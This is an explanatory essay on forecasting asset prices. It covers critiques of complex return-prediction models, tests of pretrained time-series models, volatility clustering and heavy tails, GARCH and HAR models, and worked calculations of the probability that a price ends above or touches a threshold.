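Nagel's paper responds to Kelly and Malamud's test, which used artificial predictors with constant volatility. Holding volatility constant removed the volatility timing as well as any information about returns. Nagel instead rebuilt each predictor by randomly flipping the sign of its monthly surprises, which preserves the persistence and changing volatility but destroys much of the information about returns. The large model's information ratio (its alpha divided by the standard deviation of the return that the market does not explain) fell only from 0.255 to 0.228. Nagel's test can't rule out that volatility itself predicts returns, because the rebuilt predictors still contain it.

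Whether the simple rule summarises something the complex model discovered is harder to settle by experiment. But Nagel derives the momentum weights from the method itself, without using the returns, so the model did not discover them in the data.

Nagel also calculates how well the regression could do if returns depended on 12,000 unrelated predictors. At the noise level that Malamud and colleagues assume in their theory, 12 months of data would give an annual Sharpe ratio of only 0.017. Even without noise, the ratio would be about 0.10, because 12 observations span only 12 directions in a 12,000-dimensional space. This limit may be too strict for the actual model, whose features are closely related because they all come from the same 15 series.

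Guo and colleagues added an intercept to the original model so that the regression could fit the average return without using any features. The model's forecasts then closely tracked the average return of the past 12 months. Without a penalty on the coefficients, its R² against that average was −1 per cent from 1931 to 2020. When Guo and colleagues set the penalty each month by how well it had worked on recent data, they chose the largest one available in 48 per cent of months. A penalty that large nearly removes the features' effect on the forecasts. The researchers also trained the model on predictors from randomly chosen other periods. The real predictors gave a Sharpe ratio at only the 33rd percentile of those trials.

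An average of 12 monthly returns is a weak baseline. If returns are unpredictable, estimating their mean from 12 observations adds one twelfth, or about 8 per cent, to the squared error. A model that is only as accurate as this average should therefore have a clearly larger error than a forecast that uses the long-run mean. The Sharpe ratio does not reveal this weakness because it stays the same when every forecast is multiplied by the same number.

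The 12-month average was useful for timing the market before 1975, when its alpha had a t-statistic of 3.0. After 1975 neither the average nor the large model had a significant alpha. Both had Sharpe ratios of about 0.35, compared with 0.56 for holding the market throughout.

The evidence on this model favours Nagel. The strategy's profits came mostly from a pattern that faded half a century ago, and the strategy would have traded on that pattern whether or not it existed. Nagel accepts the broader argument for complexity and expects large models with suitable shrinkage to beat arbitrarily simple ones, given enough data.

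### Ranking stocks instead of timing the market

Forecasters have more data for predicting which stocks will do better than others than for predicting the market's return. Each month adds one observation of the market's return but thousands of observations of individual stocks. Ranking stocks also doesn't require a forecast of the overall market, because the ranking stays the same if every stock returns 5 percentage points more than expected.

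Very weak forecasts can be valuable for ranking stocks. Suppose a signal has a correlation of 0.02 with next month's return, which is an R² of 0.04 per cent. Using it to time the market earns a Sharpe ratio of about 0.02 a month, or 0.07 a year. An investor who applies an equally good signal to 1,000 stocks with independent returns, buying some and shorting others, earns a ratio √1,000 times as high, or about 2.2 a year. Real stocks move together and cost money to trade, so the actual ratio would be much lower, but the advantage of ranking is still large.

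Kelly reports that complex models roughly double the performance of standard ones in well-known forecasting and portfolio problems. The stock-ranking models used monthly returns on American stocks from 1963 to 2021 and 130 characteristics per stock, such as size and profitability. Nagel finds the stock-ranking results more plausible than the market-timing ones. The stock-ranking model does substantially better with 30 years of training data than with 12 months, as it should if it is learning something, while the market-timing model does better with 12 months than with longer windows.

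Pretrained models have a mixed record at ranking stocks. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin report that Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested several on next-day returns for stocks around the world. Models trained on general data did worse than standard machine-learning methods, even after further training on financial data. Models trained only on financial data closed much of the gap.

The M6 competition of 2022–23 tested live forecasts of how 100 assets would rank. Half were American stocks and half were exchange-traded funds. Every four weeks, teams estimated the probability that each asset would finish in each fifth of the ranking. The benchmark set all these probabilities at 20 per cent. Of the 163 teams in the final standings, about 23 per cent beat this benchmark over the year. About 29 per cent beat a separate investment benchmark, which held all 100 assets in equal amounts.

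If the ranking of stocks were unpredictable, any forecast other than equal probabilities would worsen a team's expected score, so most teams should do worse than the benchmark and a minority should beat it by luck. The 23 per cent success rate is therefore weak evidence of skill. A team could also beat the benchmark without predicting the direction of any price, because volatile stocks are more likely than stable ones to finish in either the top or the bottom fifth.

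### Pretrained models on five American stocks

In June 2026, Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin published their own test of whether pretrained models could forecast the returns of single stocks, using Apple, Amazon, Google, JPMorgan and Meta. They compared six pretrained models with five neural networks that they trained separately on each stock. Each model received 512 past daily returns and forecast the next 20, in ten test windows between August 2024 and February 2026. They scored each model by how much lower its mean absolute error was, in percent, than that of a zero-return forecast.

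Pretrained models had the lowest error in eight of ten comparisons, one for each stock and each of two definitions of return. Most of them still had higher errors than the baseline forecast of zero return. On Apple, JPMorgan and Meta, the best models had errors 3 to 5 per cent higher than the baseline. PatchTST, the transformer that did badly on the euro-dollar rate in Andreoletti's experiment, had no positive score in the published results. A simple regression on the previous day's return beat the baseline on four of the five stocks, but by less than half a per cent.

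Two of the ten model-and-stock pairs in the significance tests beat the baseline at the 5 per cent level. Chronos reduced the error on Amazon by 8.6 per cent and Moirai-2.0 reduced the error on Google by 22.9 per cent, both with a p-value of 0.042. Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin did not adjust these p-values for the number of tests. The usual adjustment for ten tests requires a p-value below 0.005, and neither result meets that threshold. If the ten tests were independent and no model had any skill, two or more p-values this low would occur about 6 per cent of the time. In half of the pairs, the model had already done best on its stock, which makes low p-values more likely.

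Noguer i Alonso and Pereira Franklin call the gains small and sparse, but the Google result is too large to believe. If errors are roughly normal, cutting the mean absolute error by 22.9 per cent cuts the squared error by about 40 per cent. That is equivalent to an R² of about 40 per cent against the baseline, while typical R² values for stock returns are below 1 per cent. One possible reason is leakage of test data into training, since Moirai-2.0 appeared in November 2025, more than a year into the test period.

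The published scores also suggest that the models were not all tested in the same way. On Apple, TimesFM-2.5 had a lower error than Chronos but did 3 per cent worse than the zero forecast, while Chronos did 0.7 per cent better than it. These figures imply that the zero forecast's mean error was 1.01 per cent a day in the TimesFM-2.5 comparison and 1.22 per cent in the Chronos comparison, although it should be identical if both models forecast the same days. The count of eight wins is therefore weak evidence of which models are better.

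### Why funding spreads are easier to forecast than returns

In August 2026, the US Office of Financial Research released a much broader test, *An Open Benchmark for Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Methods across Financial Markets*. Bejarano, Desai and colleagues (2026) prepared data on shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and other assets using the standard methods for each market, then ran about a dozen forecasting methods on the same data. Each method received only the past values of the series it had to forecast.

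*Do Deep Learning Methods Improve Financial Forecasts?* (Office of Financial Research, 2026) used 25 datasets, of which 12 contained asset returns and five contained basis spreads. Basis spreads are gaps between prices or interest rates that should be nearly equal if traders could borrow and trade freely, such as the gap between the price of a Treasury bond and the price implied by futures on it. The R² figures below compare each group of methods with the historical average of the series.

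| Methods | Median R², returns | Mean R², returns | Median R², basis spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical statistical | −3.8% | −7.9% | 56.9% |
| Hybrid | −2.5% | −34.7% | 62.1% |
| Deep learning | −2.9% | −25.8% | 62.4% |

No group of methods beat the historical average on returns. The hybrid and deep-learning methods have much worse means than medians, so they must have failed badly on some datasets.

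Part of the contrast comes from the baseline. A spread that is high this month will probably be high next month, so the historical average is easy to beat. If 79 per cent of a spread's deviation from its mean carries over from one period to the next, the best one-period forecast has an R² of 0.79², or 62 per cent, against the historical average. Repeating the latest value has an R² of 2 × 0.79 − 1, or 58 per cent. Most of the apparent success in forecasting spreads could therefore come from knowing the latest value. The level of a share price would also look highly predictable against its historical average, even if the price followed a random walk.

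The newer methods probably detected patterns beyond persistence. The median MASE on spreads was 0.69 for classical methods and 0.49 for deep learning, a clearer gain than the rise in R² from 57 to 62 per cent. However, a low MASE does not prove that the methods beat a no-change forecast on the test data. The Office attributes the newer methods' success to recurring patterns, such as funding pressure at the end of each quarter.

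Competition removes predictable changes from share prices more easily than from funding spreads. Traders who foresee a rise in a share price can buy now, which pushes the price up until the predictable rise is gone. They may also foresee that a funding spread will widen at the end of the quarter, but the trade that would narrow it requires borrowed money just when borrowing is difficult. The pattern can therefore continue even though traders know about it.

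*Mind the naive forecast!* (2025) compared statistical methods with several kinds of neural network and other machine-learning models. None consistently beat the no-change forecast on exchange rates and stock prices, but many beat it significantly on macroeconomic price indices, which are more predictable. The machine-learning models lost more accuracy than the statistical ones on highly volatile series.

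### Professional forecasters

Professional forecasters can use news and judgement as well as past data, but their record is no better. The CFA Institute's *Dumb Alpha* (2015) describes studies by Markus Spiwoks and colleagues of analysts' three- and twelve-month forecasts for stock markets, interest rates and exchange rates. None of the sets of forecasts for the four countries studied beat the assumption that the market would stay where it was.

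About 98 per cent of the interest-rate forecasts matched conditions on the day they were made more closely than conditions on the day they were meant to predict. The best forecast of a martingale is its current value, so this is not the sign of failure that the article takes it to be. The analysts' mistake was to adjust the current rate in ways that made their forecasts less accurate than the unadjusted rate would have been.

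Averaging analysts' forecasts removes some of their error. In a study of American interest rates, about 90 per cent of forecasts were less accurate than the analysts' consensus. If each analyst adds independent noise to the current rate, the average of 25 forecasts has one twenty-fifth of the noise variance of a single forecast. Averaging does not remove mistakes that analysts share, so a consensus can be more accurate than nearly all its members and still be less accurate than a forecast of no change.

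Predictions of whether prices will rise or fall have done no better. CXO Advisory Group graded 6,582 public forecasts that 68 experts made about the American stock market, mostly from 2005 to 2012, and judged about 47 per cent correct. Because the market rose in most months of that period, someone who always predicted a rise would probably have scored higher.

Company finance chiefs are also far too confident about the market. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of American stock returns from financial executives over ten years. Each executive gave a range meant to contain the actual return 80 per cent of the time, but the ranges contained it only 36 per cent of the time.

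## Volatility clustering and heavy tails around a flat mean

The finance chiefs had mostly misjudged how far the market could move, and a flat forecast would not have corrected that mistake. But the size of a price move is much easier to predict than its direction, and the sizes of recent moves are a good guide to how large the next one will be.

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards American technology companies, fell 5.5 per cent. The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026) links the fall to fears that Democratic gains in the midterm elections would bring tougher scrutiny of AI and delay new data centres. Past prices gave no useful sign of whether the index would rise or fall that day. After the fall, though, a forecaster had good reason to expect unusually large moves in both directions for several weeks.

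### A known volatility times an unknown shock

Noguer i Alonso writes the next return as a product:

r(t+1) = σ(t) ε(t+1).

Here σ(t) is the volatility for the next day, which the forecaster already knows at date t, and ε(t+1) is a shock with a conditional mean of zero and a conditional variance of one. Because σ(t) is known, it can move outside the conditional mean:

E[r(t+1) | I(t)] = σ(t) E[ε(t+1) | I(t)] = 0,

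E[r(t+1)² | I(t)] = σ(t)² E[ε(t+1)² | I(t)] = σ(t)².

The first line makes the price a martingale, however σ(t) behaves. The second makes the expected squared return predictable.

Under a martingale model, returns are uncorrelated with one another, but squared returns can still be correlated. *Quantitative methods in finance*, a set of lecture notes by Vansteenberghe (2026), describes returns as "unpredictable in level, predictable in scale". Suppose that volatility is 1 per cent a day for a year and 3 per cent a day for the next. In either year, yesterday's return doesn't help predict the sign of today's, but its size helps indicate whether this is the low-volatility or the high-volatility year.

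### What Cont found across markets

In *Empirical properties of asset returns*, Cont (2001) collected eleven "stylized facts", regularities that earlier researchers had found in many markets. The first is that returns have almost no linear autocorrelation, except over intervals of up to about twenty minutes. The exception arises partly because successive trades alternate between the price at which dealers buy and the slightly higher price at which they sell, so recorded prices move up and down even when dealers' quotes don't change.

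By contrast, absolute returns, which ignore the sign, have a positive autocorrelation that declines roughly as a power of the lag. The exponent is between 0.2 and 0.4, so doubling the lag reduces the autocorrelation by only 13 to 24 per cent. With an exponent of 0.3, an autocorrelation of 0.20 at one day would still be 0.10 at ten days, 0.05 at a hundred and 0.025 at a thousand.

Mandelbrot described volatility clustering as early as 1963, in *The Variation of Certain Speculative Prices*. He wrote that "large changes tend to be followed by large changes-of either sign", and credited the economist Hendrik Houthakker with stressing this for daily cotton prices. The observation appears only in the paper's last section, as a refinement to his main model, which assumed that successive changes were independent.

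Markets have changed a great deal since Cont compiled his list. Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, report that the typical gap between trades in the thirty Dow Jones shares shrank from about 23 seconds in the mid-1990s to less than a thousandth of a second in 2018–19. They were the first to test all eleven of Cont's facts on one set of shares. In the intraday returns of these shares from October 2018 to March 2019, they found clear evidence for eight facts and none for the other three. But five months is a short period, and a pattern missing from intraday returns may still exist in daily ones.

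### How heavy the tails are

Researchers describe heavy tails with an exponent k. For large x, the probability of a move bigger than x is roughly

P(|r| > x) ≈ C / x^k,

where C is a constant. On a chart of the logarithm of frequency against the logarithm of size, such a tail is a straight line with a slope of −k. The smaller the exponent, the more common extreme moves are. The variance is finite only if k is above 2, and the kurtosis only if k is above 4. (Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the squared variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution.)

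| Distribution | Tail exponent | How much rarer are moves twice as large? |
|---|---|---|
| Mandelbrot's fit to cotton prices | 1.7 | 3.2 times |
| "Inverse cubic law" for shares | 3 | 8 times |
| Student t with four degrees of freedom | 4 | 16 times |
| Upper end of Cont's range | 5 | 32 times |
| Normal, from 3 to 6 standard deviations | None | 1.4 million times |

Mandelbrot examined daily cotton prices from 1900–05 and 1944–58 and monthly prices from 1880–1940. The distributions of price changes in all three samples had nearly the same shape and differed mainly in scale. He fitted them with a stable distribution, which keeps its shape when independent draws are added together. The normal distribution is stable with an exponent of 2, and all other stable distributions have lower exponents and infinite variance. With an exponent of 1.7, the typical price change over 21 trading days is 21^(1/1.7),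 or 6.0, times the daily one, compared with √21, or 4.6, under the usual square-root rule.

If returns had infinite variance, every forecast would have infinite expected squared error, which would undermine the case for the flat forecast. Cont concluded that the tail exponent lies between 2 and 5 in most data, which implies finite variance in those data. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) cites work from 1999 and 2003 that put the exponent at about 3, a result known as the inverse cubic law.

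A measured tail exponent above 2 could still come from a stable distribution. Mandelbrot calculated that when a stable distribution's true exponent is above about 1.5, its tail looks steeper than it is in samples of ordinary size. Comparing returns across horizons gives better evidence. Under a stable distribution, monthly returns would have tails as heavy as daily ones. If the variance is finite and the dependence between returns fades, returns should look more normal as the period lengthens. Cont lists this shift toward normality as one of the eleven facts, and *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* says tails become roughly normal at horizons of several weeks to a few months. Mandelbrot's monthly cotton data did not show the shift, but later evidence from many markets does.

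Mandelbrot was also right that, when tails are heavy, a few days account for much of any large move. By 5 November the Nasdaq was nearly 12 per cent below its record of 6 October. Measured in logarithms, about 44 per cent of that decline came on the last day.

Large price jumps also affect the profits from trading rules. The filter rules that Fama later examined came from Sidney Alexander, who assumed that a trader could buy at exactly 5 per cent above a low. Mandelbrot objected that if prices jump, the trader will usually buy at a higher price and sell at a lower one than planned. Alexander's calculations therefore overstated the profits.

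### ARCH and GARCH

Robert Engle's ARCH model (1982) turned clustering into a forecasting formula. The name stands for autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which means that the variance changes over time in a way that depends on past returns. The variance for the next day is a constant plus a weighted sum of the last q squared returns:

σ²(t) = ω + a₁ r(t)² + a₂ r(t−1)² + … + a_q r(t−q+1)².

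Because volatility fades slowly, q may have to be large, and each lag adds a weight to estimate. Tim Bollerslev's generalised version, GARCH (1986), avoids this by including the previous forecast. In the most common form, GARCH(1,1),

σ²(t) = ω + α r(t)² + β σ²(t−1).

Substituting the formula into itself again and again gives

σ²(t) = ω / (1 − β) + α ( r(t)² + β r(t−1)² + β² r(t−2)² + … ).

GARCH(1,1) is therefore an ARCH model with infinitely many lags, whose weights shrink by the same proportion each day. It needs only three parameters.

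The long-run variance V follows from taking averages. Since r(t)² and σ²(t−1) have the same mean, V = ω + (α + β)V, so V = ω / (1 − α − β). For a later day, the forecaster does not yet know the squared return and replaces it with its expected value. Each extra day then multiplies the gap between the variance and V by α + β, and the forecast for h days ahead is

V + (α + β)^(h−1) (σ²(t) − V).

### Updating the forecast after the Nasdaq's fall

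The parameters below are illustrative, not estimates for the Nasdaq. Suppose that long-run volatility is 1.2 per cent a day, α is 0.08 and β is 0.90. The long-run variance is then 1.44, in squared percentage points, and ω is 0.02 × 1.44 = 0.0288. Suppose also that the model's volatility forecast for 5 November was 1.5 per cent, a variance of 2.25. After a fall of 5.5 per cent, the variance for the next day is

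0.0288 + 0.08 × 5.5² + 0.90 × 2.25 = 0.029 + 2.420 + 2.025 = 4.47.

The square root of the new variance is 2.1 per cent, and more than half of that variance comes from a single day's return. If the index had not moved at all, the forecast would have fallen to 1.43 per cent. A move of about 1.6 per cent in either direction would have left it at 1.5 per cent.

The variance is now 3.03 above its long-run level. This excess is multiplied by 0.98 each day, so it halves in ln 0.5 / ln 0.98, or about 34 trading days, by which time forecast volatility is down to 1.7 per cent. Summing the daily variances over the next 21 trading days and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 9.1 per cent for the total return, compared with 6.7 per cent if the starting volatility had stayed at 1.5 per cent. The price forecast is still the latest price.

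The steady 2 per cent daily decline is also the model's main weakness. With these parameters and normal shocks, the autocorrelation of squared returns is 0.21 at one day, 0.03 at a hundred and practically zero at a thousand. Under the power law that Cont describes, a small but noticeable correlation remains even at a thousand days.

### How surprising was a 5.5 per cent fall?

At a volatility of 1.5 per cent, the Nasdaq's fall was 3.67 standard deviations. Under a normal distribution, a fall at least that large has a probability of 0.00012, or about once in 8,100 trading days (32 years). Under a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and scaled to the same variance, the probability is 0.0033, or about once in 304 trading days (1.2 years).

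The Straits Times called it the index's biggest one-day fall in 19 months, so a larger one occurred in the spring of 2025. Two such falls in under two years are hard to reconcile with an average wait of 32 years. The comparison is rough, because volatility does not stay at 1.5 per cent.

These probabilities depend heavily on volatility. With normal shocks, a fall of 5.5 per cent would happen about once in 1,700 years at the long-run volatility of 1.2 per cent, once in 32 years at 1.5 per cent, and once in 215 trading days at the updated 2.1 per cent. A forecaster who uses a constant volatility will therefore underestimate the risk of a second large move just after the first.

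### Why clustering explains only part of the heavy tails

Changes in volatility make tails heavier even if every shock is normal. Suppose volatility is 1 per cent on nine days out of ten and 3 per cent on the tenth. The average variance is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, so the standard deviation is 1.34 per cent. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would produce a fall of at least 5.5 per cent about once in 48,000 days. The mixture produces one about every 300 days, nearly always when volatility is high. The kurtosis of the mixture is 8.3.

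The heavy tails are the same whether turbulent days come in runs or are scattered at random, but clustering lets a forecaster tell which days are likely to be turbulent. Adjusting the forecast for this removes only the part of the tails that comes from predictable changes in volatility.

The predictable part can be quite small. For GARCH(1,1) with normal shocks, the kurtosis of returns is

3 (1 − (α + β)²) / (1 − (α + β)² − 2α²),

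which is 4.4 for the illustrative parameters. Actual returns often have a much higher kurtosis. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues describe a study by Torben Andersen and Bollerslev of five-minute changes in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Dividing each change by the usual volatility for that time of day only reduced the kurtosis from 21.5 to 15.8. Cont's list likewise includes heavy tails that remain, in a milder form, after a GARCH-type correction.

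Other evidence seems to contradict this. *Scaling and shape of financial returns distributions* (2025) argues that the heavy tails result essentially from how volatility varies. Andersen and colleagues also divided each daily return of Dow Jones shares by that day's volatility, measured from five-minute returns, and the kurtosis came close to that of a normal distribution.

Both findings can be true, because they are based on different information. Volatility measured during a day includes the effect of that day's news, while a GARCH forecast is made the evening before. In the Nasdaq example, the forecast was 1.5 per cent, but intraday data might well show that volatility on 5 November was far higher, which would make the fall look ordinary after the event. A forecaster doesn't have that measurement in advance, so a GARCH model for daily returns should usually have heavy-tailed shocks, such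 as Student t shocks, as well as changing volatility.

### Falls raise volatility more than rises

GARCH(1,1) squares the return, so it treats a fall and a rise of the same size alike. In share markets, volatility usually increases more after a fall, which economists call the leverage effect. *More stylized facts of financial markets* (Bouchaud and Potters, 2001) describes this effect as close to universal. The effect is less reliable over short intervals. Ratliff-Crain and colleagues cite a study of five-minute returns on 133 stocks that found no significant effect.

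Lawrence Glosten, Ravi Jagannathan and David Runkle (1993) modified GARCH to put extra weight on the squared return after a fall. Suppose the weight is 0.13 after a fall and 0.03 after a rise, which keeps the average at 0.08. If volatility starts at 1.5 per cent, a fall of 5.5 per cent raises the next day's volatility to 2.4 per cent, while a rise of 5.5 per cent raises it to only 1.7 per cent.

The name comes from an explanation based on debt. If a company has assets of 100 and debts of 50, its shares are worth 50, and a 1 per cent change in the assets changes the value of the shares by 2 per cent. If the assets fall to 95, the shares fall by 10 per cent to 45, and a further 1 per cent change in the assets moves the shares by 2.1 per cent. Debt therefore increases volatility by about a twentieth after a 10 per cent fall in the share price, too little to account for an asymmetry like the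 one above. Another explanation reverses cause and effect, with news that makes the future look riskier leading investors to demand a higher return, so the price falls at once and the larger moves follow.

The leverage effect does not make the direction of returns predictable. Returns are correlated with later volatility, but Ratliff-Crain and colleagues note that the correlation between volatility and later returns was negligible. It does make returns over several days lopsided. If each day's shock is symmetric, the third moment of a two-day return is

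E[(r(1) + r(2))³] = 3 E[r(1) r(2)²],

because the other terms are zero. The right-hand side is negative when falls are followed by larger moves than rises are. Large losses over two days are then more likely than equally large gains, even though neither day is lopsided on its own.

### Models that use intraday data

A GARCH model updates its volatility forecast from one squared return a day, which is a noisy estimate of that day's variance. If returns are normal, the standard deviation of a squared return is √2 times the variance it estimates, an error of 141 per cent. If an index falls 3 per cent in the morning and recovers by the close, its daily return is zero, so the model would lower its forecast even though the day was turbulent.

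Realised variance is the sum of the squared returns over short intervals within the day, usually five minutes. An American trading day has 78 such intervals. If volatility is constant during the day, the error falls to √(2/78), or 16 per cent. Shorter intervals do not help much, because the bounce between buying and selling prices starts to inflate the total.

Fulvio Corsi's HAR model (2009) uses these measurements in an ordinary regression. HAR stands for heterogeneous autoregressive, and the model predicts tomorrow's realised volatility from its averages over the last day, week and month:

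forecast = b₀ + b₁ (last day) + b₂ (last week) + b₃ (last month).

The three averages together approximate the slow decay that GARCH(1,1) does not capture. According to *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), Corsi found that HAR forecast better than classical GARCH-type models. A variant, Log-HAR, applies the same regression to the logarithm of volatility, which reduces the influence of extreme days.

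On any of these measures, volatility is far more predictable than returns. In the illustrative GARCH model with normal shocks, even a perfect forecast of the variance explains only 14 per cent of the variation in the next day's squared return, because squared returns are so noisy. Realised variance gives a fairer test. Its average correlation from one day to the next is about 0.6 in the data on 40 American stocks used in *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026). A regression on the previous day alone would therefore have an R² of about 36 per cent, far above the usual figures for stock returns.

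### Neural networks against simple regressions

Brini compared nine pretrained neural models with eight econometric ones on 50 assets (the 40 stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts), using data up to January 2026. Brini re-estimated the econometric models daily on the latest 1,000 days, but gave the neural models only recent volatility as input, with no further training.

Brini scored the forecasts mainly by QLIKE, which applies the ratio-based score from Gneiting's family to variance forecasts. The loss is 0.31 when the forecast is half the realised variance and 0.19 when it is double, so QLIKE penalises underestimates more. A few extreme days also affect QLIKE less than squared error, where they can be a serious problem. In the gold data, the kurtosis of realised variance is close to the maximum possible for a sample of that size, so one day, or perhaps one faulty record,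 must account for nearly all the variation.

The figures below show each model's QLIKE divided by Log-HAR's, averaged over the 50 assets. A value below one means the model did better than Log-HAR.

| Model | One day ahead | One week ahead | One month ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| Multiplicative error model | 1.016 | 1.043 | 1.134 |
| Tiny Time Mixers (neural) | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
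| TimesFM 2.5 (neural) | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial (neural) | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai 2.0 (neural) | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Lag-Llama (neural) | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Only Tiny Time Mixers, the smallest neural model, beat Log-HAR at all three horizons, and by less than 2 per cent. Moirai 2.0, which had seemed to predict Google's returns implausibly well, did worse than Log-HAR at every horizon.

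Brini tested the multiplicative error model rather than GARCH. This model has the same form as GARCH(1,1) but uses realised volatility in place of the squared return. Its one-day error is within 2 per cent of Log-HAR's, which suggests that GARCH's disadvantage over a day comes mostly from its noisy input rather than its formula. At one month the gap is 13 per cent, which fits the idea that forecasts from this formula return to the long-run level too quickly.

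Two other studies are more favourable to neural networks. *Signal Simplification Is Not Predictive Simplification* (2026) tested an LSTM, a type of network that processes a series one step at a time, on five assets. Its mean squared error was 0.265, 13 per cent below the 0.305 of a HAR-style regression, and it had the lowest error on all five assets. Relative to a no-change forecast, which repeats the latest volatility, the LSTM had an R² of 19 per cent and the regression 7 per cent. But adding an LSTM to predict the regression's remaining errors raised the squared error to 0.359, worse than the no-change forecast. The published errors are for selected versions of each model, so part of the LSTM's lead may be due to luck in the selection.

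*A machine learning approach to volatility forecasting* (2026) also found that neural networks lowered squared error. Averaging several trained networks usually helped further, but making the networks more complex did not help much. Log-HAR was the best of the HAR models, mainly because it did better when volatility was high.

The choice of score explains part of the disagreement. In Brini's data, TimesFM 2.5 and the pretrained model Chronos-Bolt had lower squared errors than Log-HAR at every horizon, by 1 to 2 per cent for the next day. They had worse QLIKE scores than Log-HAR at longer horizons because their variance forecasts were too low. One cause is that they forecast volatility and then squared it, and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. If volatility is equally likely to be 1 or 2 per cent, its mean is 1.5 and the square of that is 2.25, but the mean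 variance is 2.5. Every model in Brini's comparison that squared a volatility forecast had this problem to some degree.

When Brini corrected the level of all the forecasts, Tiny Time Mixers no longer beat Log-HAR at one day or one week, though it still led at one month. Even without the correction, an investor who adjusts a portfolio to keep its volatility constant would gain only a few hundredths of a percentage point a year, before trading costs, by using Tiny Time Mixers instead of Log-HAR. However, the two models make different errors, and a simple average of their forecasts was as accurate as the best single model.

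## Turning a flat mean into a probability forecast

Suppose a share trades at 100 and we want the probability that it will be above 110 in 30 trading days. A forecast of no change sets only the centre of the distribution of possible prices. We also need a volatility forecast to set its width.

### The chance of finishing above 110

The simplest calculation assumes that log returns are independent and normal with constant volatility, which makes the future price lognormal. If P is today's price, K the threshold, h the number of trading days, and σ and μ the daily volatility and drift, then

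Pr( P(t+h) > K ) = Φ( (ln(P/K) + μh − σ²h/2) / (σ√h) ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The term σ²h/2 lowers the median just enough to keep the mean at today's price when there is no drift.

With a daily volatility of 1.5 per cent, the standard deviation over 30 days is 1.5 × √30, or 8.22 per cent. A rise from 100 to 110 is a log return of 9.53 per cent, and the median log return is −0.34 per cent. The threshold is therefore (9.53 + 0.34) / 8.22 = 1.20 standard deviations above the median, and a normally distributed log return has an 11.5 per cent chance of exceeding it.

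| Daily volatility | Yearly drift | Chance of finishing above 110 | Chance of finishing above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0 | 11.5% | 48.4% |
| 1.5% | 6% | 13.3% | 51.8% |
| 2.1% | 0 | 18.8% | 47.7% |

Adding a typical share's drift raises the chance of finishing above 110 by less than two percentage points. Raising volatility to 2.1 per cent, the level in the earlier GARCH example after the Nasdaq's fall, raises it by more than seven. Drift would have to be about 22 per cent a year to have the same effect, so for this question the forecaster should focus on volatility. For a threshold at today's price, drift matters more than volatility, but neither moves the probability far from 50 per cent.

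Counting calendar days as trading days causes a larger error in the forecast than ignoring the drift. Thirty calendar days contain only about 21 trading days, and the chance of finishing above 110 after 21 trading days is 7.8 per cent.

### Touching 110 before the deadline

Many questions are instead about whether a price will reach a level at any time before a date. Once a price touches 110, it has a roughly even chance of finishing above or below 110, so touching that level is about twice as likely as finishing above it.

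The exact figure is slightly more than double, because the median of a martingale with lognormal prices drifts down a little after the touch. With b = ln(K/P) and s = σ√h, the chance of touching is

Φ( −(b + s²/2) / s ) + (P/K) Φ( −(b − s²/2) / s ).

The first term, 11.48 per cent, is the chance of finishing above 110. Adding the second term, 11.96 per cent, gives a total of 23.4 per cent. This assumes someone watches the price continuously. If only daily closing prices count, the chance drops to about 19.5 per cent, because the price can pass 110 during the day and fall back by the close.

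Confusing the two events can make a fair price look too high. *Public Opinion as an Option* (2026) studies contracts on the exchange Kalshi that it treats as paying out if Bitcoin's maximum price reaches a target. It values them with a formula for the probability of finishing above the target, and switches to a probability of one once the price has crossed it. Until then, the formula gives roughly half the correct probability, so in the example, a contract fairly priced at 23 cents would look twice as expensive as it should be.

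### Simulating the distribution

The lognormal formula leaves out volatility clustering and heavy tails. Simulation can include both:

1. Start with today's price and the current volatility forecast.
2. Draw a shock from a heavy-tailed distribution with a mean of zero and a variance of one, and multiply it by the volatility to get the day's return.
3. Update the price, and update the volatility with a formula such as GARCH.
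4. Repeat for 30 days, then start again from today's price, many thousands of times.

The fraction of simulated paths that finish above 110 is the forecast probability that the price ends above 110, and the fraction whose maximum reaches 110 is the forecast probability that the price touches 110 at any point. With 10,000 paths, the standard error on a probability of 11.5 per cent is 0.3 percentage points.

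The forecaster can also draw the shocks from the share's own history, by dividing each past return by the volatility forecast for that day. But if the share rose 25 per cent last year, resampling its raw log returns builds that rise into the forecast and puts the chance of finishing above 110 at about 20 per cent. The forecaster should subtract the average return before resampling, and then check that the simulated final prices have a mean of 100.

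Heavier tails do not make every large move more likely. Suppose that daily volatility over the coming month is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.87 per cent, so that the average variance is the same as with a constant volatility of 1.5 per cent.

| Threshold | Constant volatility | Uncertain volatility |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 11.5% | 10.1% |
| 120 | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| 130 | 0.06% | 0.23% |

Uncertainty about volatility puts more probability near the centre of the distribution and in the far tails, and less in between. The plain formula therefore gives a probability that is slightly too high for a threshold of 110 and too low by a factor of almost four for a threshold of 130.

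### When the square root of time fails

Multiplying daily volatility by √30 gives 30-day volatility if returns are uncorrelated and have the same expected variance every day. That variance must be finite, but the returns don't have to be normally distributed. If each day's return had a correlation of 0.1 with the previous day's, the 30-day variance would be about 21 per cent higher, but daily returns are rarely that correlated.

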